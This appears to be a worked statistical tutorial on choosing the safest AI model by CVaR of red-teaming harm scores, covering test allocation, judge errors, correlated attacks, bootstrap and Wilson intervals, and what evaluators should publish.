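Suppose an evaluator has 12,000 tests and wants the model with the lowest CVaR at q = 1%. Models A, B and C have true CVaRs of 10, 20 and 33.5, but the evaluator doesn't know this. The evaluator uses successive rejects with the minimum formula for CVaR, dropping one model after testing each 3,000 times and choosing between the other two once each has had 4,499 tests in total. Assume for now that the tests are independent and the judge makes no mistakes.

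### The choice with 12,000 tests

After 3,000 tests, the worst 1% of a model's results is its worst 30. A typical run looks like this:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful results in 3,000 tests | 150 at 10 | 6 at 100 | 1 at 100, 30 at 30 |
| Worst 30 results | 30 at 10 | 6 at 100, 24 at 0 | 1 at 100, 29 at 30 |
| Estimated CVaR | 10 | 20 | 32.3 |

Model A's estimate is practically always 10, because it would change only if A failed fewer than 30 times. Model B's estimate varies much more, with a standard deviation of about 8, because each failure adds 100/30, or about 3.3 points, and the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

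The evaluator drops Model C first in about 90% of runs. In nearly all the others, Model B has failed unusually often, so the evaluator drops it first. This does no harm, because the evaluator then compares Model A with Model C and almost always picks Model A.

In the final comparison, the tail is the worst 45 results, and each of Model B's failures adds 2.2 points. Model B therefore beats Model A only if it has failed at most four times in 4,499 tests. The expected number is nine, so the probability is about

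$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{-9}\,\frac{9^k}{k!} \approx 0.055$$

The evaluator wrongly picks Model B in 5.5% of runs and almost never picks Model C. If the evaluator instead ran 4,000 tests on each model, it would pick wrongly about 7% of the time.

When Model B wins, its estimated CVaR averages 7.7, although the true value is 20. An evaluator who publishes the estimate used to choose a model will therefore tend to make that model look too safe. Setting aside some tests and running them on the winner afterwards gives an estimate that the selection hasn't distorted.

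### The choice with 1,200 tests

With a tenth of the budget, the first cut comes after 300 tests of each model and the final choice after 449. The tail contains three results at the first cut and between four and five at the final choice.

A single failure now adds 22 points to Model B's final estimate, so that estimate is lower than Model A's only if B never fails. The probability of that is 0.998 to the power 449, or about 41%. In those runs, the evaluator estimates a CVaR of 0 for Model B and 10 for Model A, and picks B.

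Model A can also lose to Model C or be eliminated at the first cut. If Model B has no failures in 300 tests and Model C has one moderate failure, A and C both have an estimated CVaR of exactly 10. Prashanth and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, so A is eliminated in half of these cases. The table gives the probability that each model wins.

| Total tests | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
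| 12,000 | 94.5% | 5.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1,200 | 55.6% | 40.8% | 3.6% |

The smaller evaluation would be wrong about 44% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin between A and B. With equal allocation, it would be wrong about 49% of the time.

Model B is the right choice for an evaluator who selects by mean harm, and the same schedule picks it in about 95% of runs with 12,000 tests and 70% with 1,200. Some of this success is luck. In the 41% of 1,200-test runs where Model B never fails, both methods pick it, which is right by mean harm but wrong by CVaR. A small evaluation that favours B is therefore little evidence of which measure the evaluator should have used.

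### False alarms and repeated attacks

Now suppose the judge in the larger evaluation catches every failure but also scores one harmless answer in a thousand at 100. Model A's measured CVaR rises from 10 to 18.6 and Model B's from 20 to 30. The gap widens slightly, but Model A's estimate now varies too, so the chance of wrongly picking B rises from 5.5% to about 10%.

Using variants of the same attack makes the estimated failure rate even less reliable. Suppose the evaluator writes ten variants of each attack, and in one of every 250 attack families, each variant has a 50% chance of breaking Model B. The model's failure rate is still 0.2%, but the correlation between results within a family is about 0.5.

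| Situation | Chance of wrongly picking B |
|---|---|
| 12,000 independent tests, perfect judge | 5.5% |
| The same, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless answers | 10% |
| 12,000 tests, ten variants per attack, correlation 0.5 | 28% |
| 12,000 tests, ten variants per attack, correlation 1 | 41% |
| 1,200 independent tests, perfect judge | 41% |

If all ten variants always give the same result, the evaluator has paid for 12,000 tests and learned as much as from 1,200.

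The evaluator could try to correct for the false alarms statistically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a measured rate using the judge's error rates on a human-labelled sample. Its confidence interval includes the uncertainty from both that sample and the tests. The sample would need to be large here, because even with 1,000 harmless answers labelled by people, the error in the estimated false alarm rate alone gives Model B's corrected CVaR a standard deviation of 10 points, as large as the gap between A and B.

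Using one correction for both models would cancel most of that error, provided the judge makes the same mistakes on both. If it doesn't, a shared correction can reverse the ranking, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. After a shared correction, it appeared 33 points less accurate with one judge and 22 points less accurate with another, and both 95% intervals excluded zero.

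Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, known as Youden's J, for each model. A perfect judge has a J of 1. When harm is rare, a high J can mislead. The judge with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless answers has a J of 0.999, yet it raises Model B's measured CVaR by half. If it raised false alarms only on Model A, a rate of 0.12% would close the gap between A and B. Evaluators should therefore compare the false alarm rate with the tail fraction q and with the models' failure rates.

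In this example, it's easier to have people read every result with a score of 100, which would be about 22 results across the three models. If the judge misses no failures, removing the false alarms before each cut brings the error probability back to 5.5%.

### Bootstrap intervals for CVaR

After the final comparison, the evaluator usually estimates the uncertainty in the result with a *bootstrap*, the same kind of resampling that accounts for attack templates, but applied to single tests. The evaluator recalculates Model B's CVaR on several thousand resamples of its 4,499 results and takes the middle 95% of these values as the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator records the difference between their CVaRs each time. If both models faced the same attacks, the evaluator should resample the attacks and keep the two results for each attack together.

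In the typical run, Model B has nine failures and the interval for its CVaR is about 9 to 33. Model A's interval is the single value 10. The interval for the difference, B minus A, is −1 to 23, so the evaluator has picked the right model without establishing that it is safer. That interval excludes zero only if Model B fails at least 11 times, which happens in 29% of runs.

The bootstrap can only redraw results already observed, so it is misleading when there are few tail results. With 1,200 tests, Model B often has no failures. Every resample then has no failures either, so B's interval runs from 0 to 0 and the interval for the difference runs from −10 to −10. These intervals show no uncertainty, even though the evaluator has picked the wrong model. Across all small runs with 449 tests of Model B, the nominal 95% interval contains its true CVaR only about 58% of the time.

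Several more elaborate versions also shrink to a single point when all observations are equal, according to *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends the Wilson interval for small sets of yes-or-no results because it keeps a sensible width after zero failures. For 449 clean tests, its upper limit on the failure rate is 0.85%. If each failure scored 100, Model B's CVaR could be as high as 85.

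The same method shows the uncertainty that the bootstrap misses for Model A. Model A had no result above 10 in 4,499 tests, but its rate of severe failure could still be as high as 0.085%, which would raise its CVaR to about 18. For Model B, which had nine failures, the Wilson interval gives a CVaR between 10.5 and 38. The two ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't yet tell which model is safer. Converting rates to CVaR is this simple only because each model has one observed level of harm. With several levels, the evaluator can use the bootstrap for the observed levels and add an allowance for unseen failures at the top of the scale.

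Bootstrap values also tend to be too low. Kim and Hardy (2007), in *Quantifying and Correcting the Bias in Estimated Risk Measures*, show that the estimated CVaR is too low on average and prove that the average over bootstrap samples is lower still. In Model C's typical results, the estimated CVaR is 32.3 and the bootstrap average is about 30.6. Kim and Hardy's correction adds the difference, 1.7, to the estimate, which gives about 34, close to the true 33.5. The correction works in the right direction on average, but its own random error can make a single estimate worse. It also does nothing for a model with no failures, because the estimate and the bootstrap average are both 0.

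The resulting intervals can miss the true value on one side more often than the other. In simulations of financial returns with 500 observations and q = 5%, *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) found that nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 84% to 86% of the time. The true value was more often above the interval than below it, which is the dangerous direction for a safety evaluation.

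The problem is worse when the measure of harm has no maximum, as with money lost. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) estimates the chance that a sum of random amounts exceeds a high threshold. When the amounts had heavy tails, the bootstrap greatly understated the uncertainty, even with nearly enough data to expect one such event. Estimating how heavy the tail was did identify the cases that needed more data.

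Statisticians sometimes stabilize tail estimates by trimming extreme results. Kaiser and Brazauskas (2006), in *Interval Estimation of Actuarial Risk Measures*, compared intervals for CVaR on simulated insurance claims, with and without a few unusually large values added as contamination. Methods that combined trimming with roughly the right distribution worked satisfactorily in both cases. But Kaiser and Brazauskas treated the extreme values as data that didn't belong, whereas in red-teaming, trimming Model B's nine failures would remove all the evidence against it.

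### Ties and risk tiers

Before testing, the evaluator should decide how small a difference in CVaR doesn't matter, say 3 points. A comparison can then end in three ways. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, one model is safer. If the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, the models are tied for practical purposes. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond 3 points in either direction, the result is inconclusive. The comparison of Model A with Model B is inconclusive, and calling it a tie would wrongly suggest that the evaluator had shown the two to be about equally safe.

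Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for calculating an interval for the difference between them. Abhishek and colleagues published both for their eleven models. The separate CVaR intervals overlap for 14 of the 55 pairs, but the interval for the difference includes zero for only 11. The overlap check therefore fails to separate at least three pairs that the difference does separate. The researchers warn in an appendix that overlap isn't a valid test of equality, but they use it to define risk tiers in the main text.

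Tiers have another problem, because two models can be clearly different even when neither can be separated from a third. In the typical run, the evaluator can't separate B from A or from C, but A is clearly safer than C, so putting B in a tier with either one would be arbitrary. To avoid this, the evaluator can make a shortlist by comparing every candidate with the apparent winner and keeping those that the tests haven't separated from it. Here the shortlist is A and B, and usefulness or price can decide between them if nobody can pay for more tests.

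Abhishek and colleagues also propose admitting every model whose estimated CVaR is below a chosen limit. On their scale, a limit of 4 would admit five models, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have intervals entirely below 4. An evaluator who needs assurance that a model meets the limit should compare the upper end of its interval with the limit.

### When to buy more tests

More tests are worth running if an unresolved pair matters and a realistic number would probably settle it. With about 14,000 tests of Model B instead of 4,499, the bootstrap interval for the difference would exclude zero in about 80% of runs. The first priority is therefore about 9,500 more tests of B, because its failure count causes nearly all the variation. Model C needs no more tests, but Model A does, to lower the Wilson limit on its CVaR. That limit would fall from about 18 to 12.5 after 14,000 tests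 without a result above 10.

Before running more tests, the evaluator should check that neither judge errors nor a shortage of new attacks is the larger problem. If the leading candidates together have fewer than about ten harmful results in the tail, the bootstrap is a poor guide to how many more tests are needed, and a simulation will give a better estimate.

The evaluator should decide in advance when to add tests. Someone who adds tests only when their preferred model is losing, and stops as soon as it leads, will favour that model even if every test is fair. With a fixed rule, such as one extra round of 9,500 tests if the interval includes zero, the evaluator can simulate the whole procedure and calculate its error probability.

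### What to publish

The table lists what to publish so that a reader can recalculate the result and see which decisions it depends on. Its entries are for the typical run.

| What to report | Entry for this selection |
|---|---|
| Unit of one test | One session of up to ten attempts, with the source of the attacks |
| Harm scale | 0, 10, 30 and 100, with a definition of each level |
| Risk measure | CVaR at q = 1%, chosen before testing |
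| Tests per candidate | A 4,499, B 4,499, C 3,000, and the rule for dropping candidates |
| Independent attacks | Number of attack families, and variants of each |
| Harmful results | A: 225 at 10. B: 9 at 100. C: 1 at 100 and 30 at 30 |
| Estimates and ranges | A 10 (up to 18), B 20 (10.5 to 38), C 32.3 with its range |
| Judge error | False alarms and missed failures for each model, and how many cases people checked |
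| Other tail fractions | A has the lowest CVaR below q = 2%, and B above it |
| Mean harm | A 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.33 |

The counts of harmful results are the most important entry, because readers can use them to apply their own harm scale or tail fraction. They also show how little evidence may support a precise-looking number. For example, Model C's estimated mean of 0.33 would be 0.30 without its single severe failure.

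The judge's identity belongs in the report too. Abhishek and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of their three judges and also ranked it the safest model. They tested how much the ranking depended on each judge by leaving out one at a time. Removing the OpenAI judge didn't change the order, but removing either of the other two reversed the order of three of the 55 pairs.

Fiedler's checklist also includes stating which sources of randomness an interval covers. An interval from resampling the tests doesn't include uncertainty about the judge's error rates or about attacks that nobody tried. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the checks turn out badly, instead of looking for the method that gives the most favourable estimate. For the typical run, the evaluator could write that Model A had the lowest estimated CVaR, that it was clearly safer than Model C on these attacks, and that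 4,499 tests of each were too few to establish that it was safer than Model B.
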